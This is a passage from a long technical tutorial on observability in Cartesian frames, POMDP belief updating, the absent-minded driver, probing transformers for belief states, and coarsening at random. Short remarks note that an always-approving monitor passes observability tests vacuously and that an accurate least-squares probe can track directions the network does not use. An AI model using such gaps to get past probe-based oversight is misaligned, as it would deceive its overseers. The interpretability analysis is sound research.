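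A fact must pass the column test to be observable, but passing is not enough. In the two-row umbrella matrix, every column is pure because the weather doesn't depend on the agent, yet rain is not observable. A fact S that passes is observable exactly when the number of different rows equals the number of different row patterns in the columns inside S times the number in the columns outside S, because then every pattern on one side occurs with every pattern on the other. For rain, both umbrella matrices have two patterns on each side, so they need four different rows. The first has two and the second has four, so rain is observable only in the second.

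The nightly backup is an example of what the count can recover. The reader's four policies form the rows of the frame below. Each entry is the world with that column's condition and the action that row's policy takes under it.

| | Sound | Corrupt, noticed | Corrupt, unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Always rerun | rerun | rerun | rerun |
| Rerun after "error" | keep | rerun | keep |
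| Rerun after "done" | rerun | keep | rerun |

For the fact "the backup is corrupt", the two corrupt columns have four different patterns and the sound column has two, so observing it would require eight rows, but there are only four. For "the program noticed a corruption", there are two patterns on each side, so four rows are enough. Checking the remaining facts shows that the observable ones are exactly the four sets in the sigma-field of the log. Although the names of the last two policies mention the log, the test uses only the table's entries. Someone who knew which policies were available to the reader could therefore reconstruct what the log reveals without knowing how the reader learned of errors.

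### Combining observable facts

If an agent can observe S and T, it can also observe "not S", "S or T" and "S and T". For "not S", swap a₀ and a₁. For "S or T", build the option in two steps:

1. Because S is observable, there is an option a₂ for "if S, then a₀, otherwise a₁".
2. Because T is observable, there is an option a₃ for "if T, then a₀, otherwise a₂".

In any environment where a₃ leads into T, it matches a₀. Where a₃ leads into S but not T, it matches a₂, so a₂ also leads into S and therefore matches a₀. Where a₃ leads into neither, it matches a₂, so a₂ also leads outside S and therefore matches a₁. So a₃ carries out "if S or T, then a₀, otherwise a₁". "S and T" needs no separate argument because it is the negation of "not S or not T".

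With finitely many worlds, the smallest non-empty observable sets form a partition, like the cells of an observation function. As *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes, standard models usually separate the information an agent receives from what follows logically from it, but a frame doesn't.

Controllable facts don't combine in this way. In the four-row umbrella matrix, the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella and whether its umbrella matches the weather. But "it carries an umbrella if and only if the umbrella matches the weather" is true exactly when it rains, and the agent doesn't control the rain.

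### The bystander and the meteor

The definition has some strange consequences. A bystander with one option and four environments, one for each of the worlds ur, nr, us and ns, observes everything and controls nothing. Its only option, a, must serve as both a₀ and a₁, and it carries out "if S, then a, otherwise a" for every S. An agent that chooses both the umbrella and the weather has four rows and a single column. It controls every fact that is neither inevitable nor impossible, and observes none of them.

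In a third example, a meteor may strike before the agent is born. The frame adds a column to the four-row umbrella matrix, with the meteor world m in every row. The agent no longer controls anything, because every row contains m, so no fact can hold throughout one row and fail throughout another. It can still ensure the weaker fact "if there is no meteor, it carries an umbrella". By the definition, it also observes whether the meteor strikes, even though it never exists if the meteor does strike. This is because all its options agree in the meteor column, so any option that matches a₁ in the other columns also matches a₀ in the meteor column.

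*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats observation as a matter of choices, and its closest equivalent to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. Observing S therefore does not mean being able to go and look. An agent with only one option satisfies every conditional policy vacuously. An agent that controls a fact could use that control to make any condition on the fact false, as in the umbrella contradiction above. Garrabrant also suggests handling the meteor by assuming that it does not strike, which deletes the column and restores the agent's control.

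The reply makes the definition consistent but limits what a positive result can show. A monitor that always approves has only one row, so it passes the test for every fact, including whether the system it approves is dangerous. Passing the test is evidence that an agent has information about a fact only if the agent's options lead to different worlds both when the fact holds and when it doesn't.

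The number of facts an agent can observe can fall and then rise again as it gains options. The umbrella agent observes everything when u is its only option. Adding n leaves it with only the trivial facts, and rain becomes observable once it has all four rows. Removing possible environments, by contrast, never makes an observable fact unobservable.

The result therefore depends heavily on what the modeller counts as an option. A trained neural network with fixed parameters has only one option, a single row, so it vacuously observes everything. Shah suggests treating the network as "choosing" its parameters, and hence which function of its inputs to compute. It then observes its inputs if it can compute every function of them. A real network of limited size can't, so it may fail the exact test even for its own inputs.

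### Time and the level of description

A frame has no built-in order of events. If its options are policies for a whole game and its worlds are complete games, the test covers all of the agent's decisions at once. In Shah's example, Alice plays White against Bob at chess. Bob's first move is not observable in her frame, because her own first move cannot depend on it. To describe her position after her first move, one has to externalise that move, which means moving the choice from the agent to the environment. In the new frame, Bob's first move is observable. Repeating this after every move gives a sequence of frames in which Alice loses control of some facts and becomes able to observe others.

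The same operation is needed when the backup reader can test the new copy before deciding what to do with the old one. At first the result fails the column test, because whether there is a result depends on the reader's decision to test the copy. Once that decision is treated as part of the environment, the reader's remaining choice can depend on the result.

What an agent can observe also depends on how finely the worlds are described, as *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later post in the series, explains. An option that carries out a conditional policy has to lead to the same world as the option it copies. Something inside the agent differs between the two, so the test succeeds only if the description of the worlds leaves this difference out.

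Suppose the worlds in the four-row umbrella matrix also recorded which of the four rules the agent was following. Carrying an umbrella in the rain under the rule u↔r would then be a different world from carrying one under u. Each column would contain four different worlds, so rain would be observable only if the matrix had sixteen rows, and it has four. Merging worlds can make more facts observable, and it never makes a fact unobservable if the coarser description can still express it. For a real system, the modeller has to choose a description that omits traces of the decision process, such as the time the agent spent checking the weather. If those traces matter to the problem, the system does not observe the fact exactly.

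### The eight definitions and the two readings

Garrabrant gives eight definitions of observability, in four pairs, and proves them equivalent for finite partitions of the worlds. One pair uses conditional policies directly, with one definition for single facts and the other for a whole partition. The other three pairs describe ways to split the agent into parts and recombine them, and each has a general definition and one that specifies the parts.

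One pair of operations moves control of a fact from the environment to the agent and back. In the two-row umbrella matrix, the first operation lets the agent choose the weather as well, which gives it four options and leaves the environment with nothing to decide. The second returns the choice of weather to the environment but lets the agent's other choices depend on the weather in any way. The result is the four-row matrix, which includes the two conditional policies missing from the two-row matrix. A fact is observable exactly if applying both operations gives back the original frame, so the weather is observable in the four-row matrix but not in the two-row matrix.

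Under the additive definitions in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020), an agent that can observe S splits into two agents, one with a promise that S holds and the other with a promise that it doesn't. In the umbrella example, one agent's matrix has only the rain column and the other's has only the sun column. The environment determines which game takes place, and a complete option specifies a choice for each game, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 options. This also explains why an agent can't ensure an observable fact that might be false. It would have to ensure S even in the game where S is promised to be false, which is possible only if that game has no environments.

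The multiplicative definitions divide the agent into a team. Each member faces the whole range of worlds but is powerless outside its own part of that range, meaning its choice makes no difference there. The member responsible for rain has the following matrix.

| Its choice for rain | Rain | Sun, other member carries the umbrella | Sun, other member leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | ur | us | ns |
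| Leave it at home | nr | us | ns |

The sunny worlds remain in this matrix, although the member cannot affect them. The member responsible for sun has a corresponding matrix, and the two members' choices together again give four options.

Garrabrant calls the additive reading updateful and the multiplicative reading updateless. An updateful agent that observes rain treats the sunny worlds as if they did not exist. An updateless agent still takes them into account and becomes, in effect, the part of itself that affects only rainy worlds. The definitions are equivalent here in the sense that the two readings agree for exact observation.

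He expects the additive and multiplicative readings to diverge when observation is only approximate, and for this reason he prefers the multiplicative one, even though it is more complicated. Under the multiplicative reading, a member can have a very small effect on worlds outside its part. The additive reading has no such intermediate case, because its promise removes those worlds altogether.

Suppose the backup reader can rerun a backup after "error" only by reserving server time every night in advance. On most nights the log reads "done" and the reserved time goes unused. If the worlds include this detail, the log line is no longer exactly observable, because the plan for "error" also affects the other nights. An additive treatment of the part that deals with "error" would remove those nights from its matrix, and the unused time with them. A multiplicative treatment would keep them and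 describe the part as having almost no power there. This supports Garrabrant's preference, but he does not prove a theorem about approximate observation or say how small an effect has to be.

### What the theory leaves out

The proof that the eight definitions are equivalent covers only partitions with finitely many parts. Garrabrant thinks the theory for infinite partitions is probably well behaved, but he does not develop it. Temperature readings therefore have to be divided into finitely many ranges before the results apply.

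Readers of the posts found that some steps in the proof of equivalence needed repair and that the multiplicative definitions needed an exception for frames with no possible agents. Ramana Kumar also refuted a claim Garrabrant had thought trivial, that an agent that chooses which of two games to play controls only what it could control in one of them. In Kumar's counterexample, the agent can force outcome x but not y in one game, and y but not x in the other. It controls nothing in either game, but choosing between them lets it control whether x happens. Garrabrant withdrew the claim and considered the mistake self-contained.

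The theory also assumes free choice between options, so it doesn't directly apply to a system described by deterministic physical laws. Shah warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents in a neural network. The frame makes precise what follows once somebody has decided what the agent is and which options it has.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to many agents by giving the matrix more dimensions, although the original theory can already combine agents in other ways. It also adds "manageability", which means that an agent can ensure a fact with a given degree of certainty if the other agents behave in particular ways. This relaxes the exact condition for ensuring a fact, which requires the fact to hold in every environment.

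Frames in their original form have no probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues list adding a probability measure over environments as future work. Without one, the theory cannot distinguish reliable evidence from unreliable evidence. Suppose the umbrella agent sees a weather forecast instead of the weather. Its frame has four columns, one for each combination of rain or sun with a correct or incorrect forecast, and its options are the four ways of acting on the forecast. The agent can observe the forecast if the worlds record it, but it cannot observe the rain. The frame is the same whether the forecast is right 90% of the time or only half the time.

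## Turning a history of observations into a belief

A policy assigns an action to every history, but histories grow with every step, and no agent can store a table of all of them. In a POMDP, the agent can instead keep a belief about the current state and update it after each observation. It loses nothing by doing this if its model of the world is correct.

### One step of the update

Suppose the agent has the belief b, takes the action a and then observes o. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that the action turns state s into state s′, and let O(s′, a, o) be the observation kernel. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, let the kernel depend on the action and the new state. The new belief takes three steps:

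1. Predict the new state from the old belief. Each s′ gets the probability Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), where the sum runs over all old states s.
2. Reweight the prediction by the observation, multiplying the figure for each s′ by O(s′, a, o).
3. Normalise, dividing by the sum of the reweighted figures so that the new ones add up to 1.

In one line,

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b).

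This update is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the prior. The divisor is the probability the agent assigned to the observation before seeing it. The derivation uses the Markov assumption twice, first to say that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action, and then to say that the observation depends on the past only through the new state and that action.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look identical. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If a move would take it off the row, it stays where it is. The agent starts on one of the three ordinary squares, tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time.

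| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after the first move | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Belief after not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Prediction after the second move | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Belief after not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent has seen the same thing twice, but it is now fairly confident that it is on the last square because it remembers its own moves and knows how often they fail.

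### Two doors and a tiger

The best-known example of acting on a belief is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

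Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the reweighting matters. Starting from one half, one report of "left" gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. Two such reports give

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225/0.745 ≈ 0.970.

If b is the probability the agent assigns to the tiger being on the left, opening the right door has an expected immediate reward of 10b − 100(1 − b).

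| Reports so far | Belief in "left" | Expected payoff of opening the door on the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| One "left" | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two "left" | 0.970 | +6.7 |

The most probable state is the same after one report as after two, but the best action is different, so an agent that kept only its best guess about the state would lose information it needs to choose an action. With a single action left, opening a door is better than listening only if the belief is above 0.9, where the expected payoff of opening reaches −1, the payoff of listening.

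With two actions left, the optimal policy is to listen first, whatever the agent's belief. If the agent opened a door straight away, the tiger would move, and the agent would have to take its last action with no idea where the tiger was. When the problem has no final step and later rewards count for less, Kaelbling and colleagues find that it is optimal to keep listening until one side has had two more reports than the other.

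This rule depends on the restart. If there were only one round and no discounting, waiting for a lead of three would be better, with an expected net payoff of about 5.2 compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. But waiting for a lead of three takes longer, so the agent earns less per step, about 0.98 compared with 1.08. Kaelbling and colleagues find that if listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five.

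### When a belief can replace the history

A belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that once the agent has it, the rest of the history adds nothing to its predictions. This holds because the update uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, and because the probability of the next observation and the expected reward of an action, Σ b(s) R(s, a), depend on the past only through the belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give every future the same probability under any plan. In the tiger problem, "left, right, left, left" and "left, left" both lead to a belief of 0.970, so the agent has no reason to treat them differently.

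An optimal policy can therefore take the belief as its input. This turns a POMDP into a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the reward assigned to a belief is the agent's true expected reward, because the belief gives the true probabilities of the states. The agent is therefore not rewarded merely for believing that things are going well. This argument depends on a correct model, and an agent with a wrong one can expect a high reward when its true expected reward is low.

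Suppose that in 15% of rounds every report the agent hears is wrong, and in the other rounds every report is correct. A single report is still 85% accurate, but a second adds no information. After two reports of "left", the correct belief is therefore still 0.85, and opening the door on the right has an expected payoff of −6.5. An agent that assumes independent errors calculates +6.7. After ten reports of "left", it puts the chance of error at about 3 in 100 million, when it is really 15%.

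The repair is to add a state variable that records whether the agent's hearing is reversed in this round. This is possible because, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, the Markov property belongs to a model, not to the system it describes.

If the model is wrong, discarding the history also discards evidence of the error. If the agent listened ten times in each round, independent errors would produce at least one disagreement in about 80% of rounds. The faulty hearing would never produce any, so a record of twenty rounds would make the mistake obvious. The belief contains no trace of the mistake, because the agent resets the belief after opening each door. Anyone unsure of a model should therefore keep the raw observations, even if the model implies that they are redundant. The kernel can also be wrong because somebody chose which reports to pass on, which is the subject of the next section.

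### Predictions instead of hidden states

A belief is about hidden states, which people may never be able to check. A predictive state representation, or PSR, instead describes the agent's situation entirely in terms of future observations. It uses tests, which are sequences of actions and observations such as "listen, hear left". A test's prediction, given a history, is the probability of its observations if the agent takes its actions. A PSR consists of the predictions for a set of tests, chosen so that they determine the prediction for every other test. These predictions are therefore also a sufficient statistic. In a linear PSR, every other prediction is a weighted sum of the ones in the set.

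In the tiger problem, let q be the probability that the agent will hear "left" if it listens. It is 0.5 at the start. The agent can update it directly:

- after hearing "left", the new q is 1 − 0.1275/q;
- after hearing "right", the new q is 0.1275/(1 − q).

The constant is 0.85 × 0.15, the probability of hearing "left" and then "right", which is the same wherever the tiger is. One report of "left" raises q to 0.745, and a second raises it to about 0.829. These formulas contain no term for the tiger's position, and someone with only a record of the reports could estimate the constant by counting.

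A POMDP with n states always has a linear PSR with at most n tests, so a PSR never needs more numbers than a belief. For the tiger, the two tests "listen, hear left" and "listen, hear right" are enough. A PSR can need fewer numbers than a belief because it merges states that produce the same observations whatever the agent does. Like the merged model described earlier, a PSR for the original backup log therefore can't show whether the copy is sound.

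Rewards can cause a similar problem. The tiger agent can't use q to choose a door unless it also knows how reports relate to payoffs. If it observed its payoffs, tests such as "open the door on the right, receive 10" could provide this information.

### A driver who cannot tell two exits apart

An agent that uses beliefs or PSRs must carry its summary from one step to the next, but sometimes a much smaller summary is enough. The rule for the tiger problem needs only a counter for the current lead, with five possible values. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a rule a plan graph, and can extract one automatically from the solution of some POMDPs. But they know of no general limit on the graph's size in terms of the size of the problem.

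Kaelbling and colleagues note that a robot with no memory and a deterministic rule tends to get stuck in loops, and that randomising can help. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example of how much it can help. A driver's route has two exits that look the same, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for passing both.

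If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is largest when he continues with probability p = 2/3, which gives 4/3. Always continuing gives only 1, and always leaving gives 0. Tossing a coin before the trip to choose between these two plans can't give more than 1, so to do better he has to randomise separately at each exit. (By contrast, the forgetful program that had to pick the same server twice did worse with separate coin tosses.) If he could remember one bit, whether he had passed an exit, he could get 4.

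The dispute is about what the driver should think once he reaches an exit. In a passage quoted on the notes page *paradox of the absentminded driver*, Piccione and Rubinstein consider a driver who has decided to continue at both exits. When he reaches an exit, he concludes that there is a one-half probability that it is the first. Leaving would then have an expected payoff of 2, and continuing would have a payoff of 1, so he wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same. But if he then infers that he would have left at the first exit, he must still be at the first exit, where he should continue.

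A driver who continues with probability 2/3 has another problem, because he can calculate the probability that he is at the first exit in two plausible ways. Over many trips, he reaches the first exit every time and the second exit two thirds of the time, so 3/5 of the exits he reaches are first exits. Alternatively, he can count trips. On one third of them he reaches only the first exit, and on the rest he is equally likely to be at either, which gives 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The methods differ in whether a trip that reaches both exits counts once or twice.

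His best choice also depends on what he thinks he is deciding. He may think his choice determines what he does at this exit and any later one, or only at this one, while he continues with probability 2/3 at the other. The best probability of continuing in each case is as follows.

| Belief that this is the first exit | Choice covers this exit and any later one | Choice covers only this exit |
|---|---|---|
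| 3/5 | 1/3 | any probability is equally good |
| 2/3 | 5/12 | 1 |

He has a reason to abandon his plan in every case except the one where his belief is 3/5 and he is choosing for this exit alone. In that case, continuing and leaving both have an expected payoff of 1.6.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver's considerations at the planning stage differ from those at the exit, but without paradox or inconsistency. The driver case in the table shows how both can be true. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* instead attributes the problem to the formulation. It argues that an information set should never contain two decision nodes on the same path, and that decision problems can always be written so that none does. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein reply to their critics that they originally aimed to point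 out major problems with the usual model of imperfect recall.

A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute to choose the driver's policy. They can compare whole policies before the trip, and 2/3 is best on that comparison whatever the driver should believe on the way. The designer of a program that restarts between calls and may receive the same input twice can do the same. The dispute matters if the program has to work out its own best action on each call, because its answer then depends on both choices in the table.

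### How hard it is to plan

Updating a belief over n states takes roughly n² multiplications per step. Finding the best policy is much harder, because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do after every observation that might follow. The tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has 3³ = 27 deterministic plans for two steps and 3¹⁵, about 14 million, for four.

Most of these plans are never the best choice. The expected payoff of a fixed plan is the average of its payoffs in each state, weighted by the belief. So if there are two states, each plan's payoff is a straight line when graphed against the belief, and a planner only has to keep the plans whose lines are highest for some belief. For two steps of the tiger problem, it keeps 5 of the 27 plans. In other problems, the number it has to keep can grow exponentially.

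The main complexity results concern yes-or-no versions of the planning problem.

| Setting | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no more steps than there are states | Does some policy reach a given expected reward? | PSPACE-complete |
| One agent, unlimited steps | Does some policy reach the goal with more than a given probability? | Undecidable |
| Two or more agents with separate observations, fewer steps than there are states | Does some combination of policies reach a given expected reward? | NEXP-complete |

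PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for these problems, and most researchers think none exists. NEXP-complete problems are among the hardest for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and it is proven that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs.

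The problem is harder with several agents because each one needs more than a belief about the world. The others' actions depend on what they have observed, so each agent also has to consider the others' possible histories. If the agents shared all their observations immediately, they would have a common belief and could plan like a single agent.

These results describe the worst case, and particular problems can be easy, as the tiger problem is. With discounting, a planner can get arbitrarily close to the best infinite-horizon value by looking far enough ahead. For example, if rewards are never larger than 100 in size and each step counts for 95% of the one before, everything after the first 200 steps changes the total by at most 0.07. Some questions about unlimited horizons are also decidable, such as whether a policy can reach a goal with probability 1, although answering this may take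 exponential time. Approximate planners, which consider only a sample of the beliefs an agent might reach, have handled problems with millions of states.

A trained system may still make good use of partial information despite these results. It needs only a policy that works on the problems it encounters, and training may find one without solving the planning problem exactly.

### Belief states inside trained networks

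Predicting text requires a belief, just as acting does. Suppose a hidden Markov model generates the text. At each step, its hidden state changes at random and it emits a symbol. Such a model is a POMDP without actions. The best prediction of the next symbol uses a belief about the hidden state, so a network that predicts well might compute one.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained a four-layer network to predict the symbols of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. They then calculated the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear regression, called a linear probe, from the network's internal activations to these beliefs. The correct beliefs form a fractal pattern in a triangle,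 and the probe recovered it from the last layer, even on inputs left out of the fit. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the recovered pattern collapsed to a point.

In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so experiments on it can't show that the network represents more than its next prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, in which two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but predicting the third correctly requires remembering the first. This process has 36 possible beliefs, and many share the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol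 probabilities. The probe needed the activations of all layers together because no single layer contained the whole belief.

Many different hidden Markov models can generate the same text, so a network can't identify the real hidden states from the text alone. Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent beliefs over the hidden states of the smallest model that correctly predicts the whole future. This is close to a PSR, and as with a PSR, there is no reason to expect the network to represent a difference that never shows up in the text. They say they tested only whether the network represents the result of Bayesian updating, not whether it performs the updating.

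Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 networks on Mess3 for ten times as long. The probe's error and the prediction error both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. In one run that was ten times longer still, the probe's error eventually rose and seemed to level off. One explanation he offers is that a finite network can't represent the exact beliefs and settles on an approximation.

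A probe's high accuracy doesn't by itself show that training produced the representation. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states, in three versions that made the state progressively harder to infer from the symbols. Probes recovered the beliefs with R² values of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777. But probes on untrained networks of the same design did about equally well, and a probe that saw only the last four symbols did as well or better. A transformer passes its recent inputs through its layers even before training, and for these processes the recent inputs are nearly enough to calculate the belief. The shuffling test, which *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also applies to large pretrained models, checks whether a probe could fit any target at all. It can't show that training produced the representation,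 because an untrained network's activations can contain enough information about the belief to pass.

An accurate probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues. They changed its activations along the directions the probes had identified and checked whether its predictions changed as they should for the new belief. They compared an ordinary least-squares probe, which Shai and colleagues had used, with a ridge probe, which penalises large weights, and a method that searches for directions by their effect on the output.

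| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after changing the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search by effect on the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The least-squares probe read the belief most accurately but was by far the worst way to steer the network. It weights each direction by that direction's covariance with the belief divided by its variance, so it can put a large weight on a direction in which the activations hardly vary, even if the network doesn't use it. The directions it found were almost at right angles to those that affected the output. The network does use something that behaves like a belief, but the most accurate probe read the belief from other directions. A monitor built on that probe could therefore report the network's "belief" accurately while relying on activations that have almost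 no influence on what the network does. Because the experiment used Mess3, even the successful interventions can't separate the belief from the next-symbol probabilities.

Large language models not trained on such processes show similar patterns. Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that these models can learn to predict hidden Markov models from examples in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) build on this result in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

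Two of the four families of processes allow a clear comparison with next-symbol probabilities, and in those two the activations contained information about the belief beyond what those probabilities could explain. But not all of the high R² is evidence of such information, because in three of the families probes also recovered beliefs surprisingly well from activations on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. This agrees with what Abdullah X found for untrained networks. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes on which the models predicted well, so their results don't show how often such representations occur.

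Balcells and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence. They chose the directions to change by fitting a separate regression from beliefs to activations, instead of using the weights of a least-squares probe. When they replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved to those the new belief implies, and for replacements in the later layers they were about as accurate as the unmodified model's. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. The change could still have come from the part of the belief that determines the next-symbol probabilities. They also changed beliefs in ways that left those probabilities alone, and could detect the change in later layers, but they leave open whether it affects predictions further ahead.

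Two other papers use material closer to ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a language model learned from natural-looking documents written by another model, which was steered by a hidden variable with eight values. A ridge probe on the model that learned from the documents recovered a noisier version of the best possible belief about this variable. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) examines models that learned to recommend flights by imitating a Bayesian assistant. Probes could read the prior, the likelihood and the posterior about a user's preferences from the middle layers onward, but the paper leaves open whether the models' recommendations depend on these quantities.

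## Updating on reports that were selected

The belief update in the last section needs the probability of an observation in each state. When the observation is a true statement, this is the probability that the person or program reporting would make that statement in that state, and not another true one. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) distinguishes "U has occurred" from "U is observed", where U is the set of states in which the statement is true. A reader who conditions on the first event only rules out the states in which the statement is false, and can end up with the wrong belief even if every report is accurate.

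### Three components and one report

Suppose exactly one of three components A, B and C is faulty, each with probability 1/3. A reporter who knows which one it is must name a sound component other than A. If B is faulty, the reporter names C, and if C is faulty, the reporter names B. If A is faulty, the reporter can name either, and names B with probability q.

The report "B is sound" can then come about in two ways. Either A is faulty and the reporter chose B, which has probability q/3, or C is faulty and the reporter had no choice, which has probability 1/3. So

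P(A faulty | reporter names B) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q).

After "C is sound", the same calculation gives (1 − q)/(2 − q).

| How the reader updates | Chance that A is faulty after "B is sound" | Chance that A is faulty after "C is sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, with q = 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Correctly, with q = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Correctly, with q = 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| By ruling out the named component | 1/2 | 1/2 |

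The last row can't be right for both reports. If the probability that A is faulty rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever component the reporter names, the reader could have raised it to 1/2 before hearing the report. The correct posteriors for the two reports must average 1/3 when weighted by the probability of each report.

This is the Monty Hall problem. A is the door the contestant picked, the fault is the car, and the reporter is the host, who opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat. If the host tosses a coin to choose a door when both hide goats, the contestant wins a third of the time by staying and two thirds by switching.

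The same report from a different reporter can justify a different belief. Suppose the reporter tosses a coin to choose between B and C, tests that component and reports the result, good or bad. The report "B is sound" then has probability 1/2 whether A or C is faulty, so A and C are equally likely to be the faulty component, and ruling out B gives the right answer. This reporter could have announced that B was faulty. The first reporter never announces a fault and so always names B when C is faulty, which is why the first reporter's statement makes C more likely than A to be faulty (unless q = 1).

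### When simple conditioning is correct

Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, treat rounded, censored and missing data as one problem. In each case, the observer receives a set of possible values instead of the exact value. Their condition for ignoring how the set came about is called coarsening at random. For every set U that the observer might receive,

P(report U | s) must be the same for every state s in U that has positive probability.

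In the component example, the reporter says "B is sound" with probability q if A is faulty and probability 1 if C is faulty, so the condition requires q = 1. The reporter says "C is sound" with probability 1 − q if A is faulty and probability 1 if B is faulty, so the condition also requires q = 0, and no reporter can satisfy both requirements.

Heitjan and Rubin add a second condition for learning the probabilities themselves from data, that the data and the coarsening process have distinct parameters. If one unknown disk-failure rate determined both how many backups go bad and how many log lines disappear, ignoring the number of missing lines would waste evidence about the rate.

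In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) compare two probability spaces. The simple space, which they call naive, contains only the states. The protocol-based space, which they call sophisticated, contains every pair of a state and a report that could be made in that state. Conditioning in the protocol-based space is correct if that space's probabilities are correct. Conditioning in the simple space gives the same beliefs exactly when coarsening at random holds.

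The condition always holds if no two possible reports can be true in the same state, since each state then allows only one report. The lines "done" and "error" in the backup log can't both be true, so the earlier calculation of 4.3% needed no separate model of how the program selected which line to write. Grünwald and Halpern prove that no other arrangement guarantees the condition. If there are two possible reports and both can be true in the same state, the condition can hold only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. With three possible reports, it can hold in a few special cases, for example if the reporter may name any sound component, including A, and tosses a fair coin to choose between the two that qualify.

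Jaeger gives a quick test that needs no probabilities. For each state, the test lists all the reports the reporter ever makes that would be true in that state. If one state's list contains all of another's and at least one more report, the condition fails. The condition gives each report the same probability in every state where it is true, and the probabilities on each list must add up to 1. If they add up to 1 on the shorter list, they add up to more than 1 on the longer one. In the component example, the list for a faulty C contains only "B is sound", while the list for a faulty A contains both reports, so the condition fails. A case can pass the test and still be unable to satisfy the condition, and Jaeger describes one with five states and six reports.

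The most natural way to satisfy the condition is to choose a sensor at random, without regard to the state, and report its reading, as the reporter who tests B or C does. In *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, Gill and Grünwald (2008) conclude that mechanisms that satisfy the condition in any other way will be very rare in practice. The reporter who may name any sound component does satisfy it in another way, but even a slightly biased coin would break the condition.

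Reports alone cannot refute coarsening at random, however many there are. Suppose half of the past reports are "B is sound" and the other half are "C is sound". If A is always the faulty component and the reporter tosses a coin to choose between the two reports, the condition holds and the reports look the same. To rule this out, the reader has to know that B and C sometimes fail too, so someone must have established the true state in at least some cases.

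### Modelling the protocol

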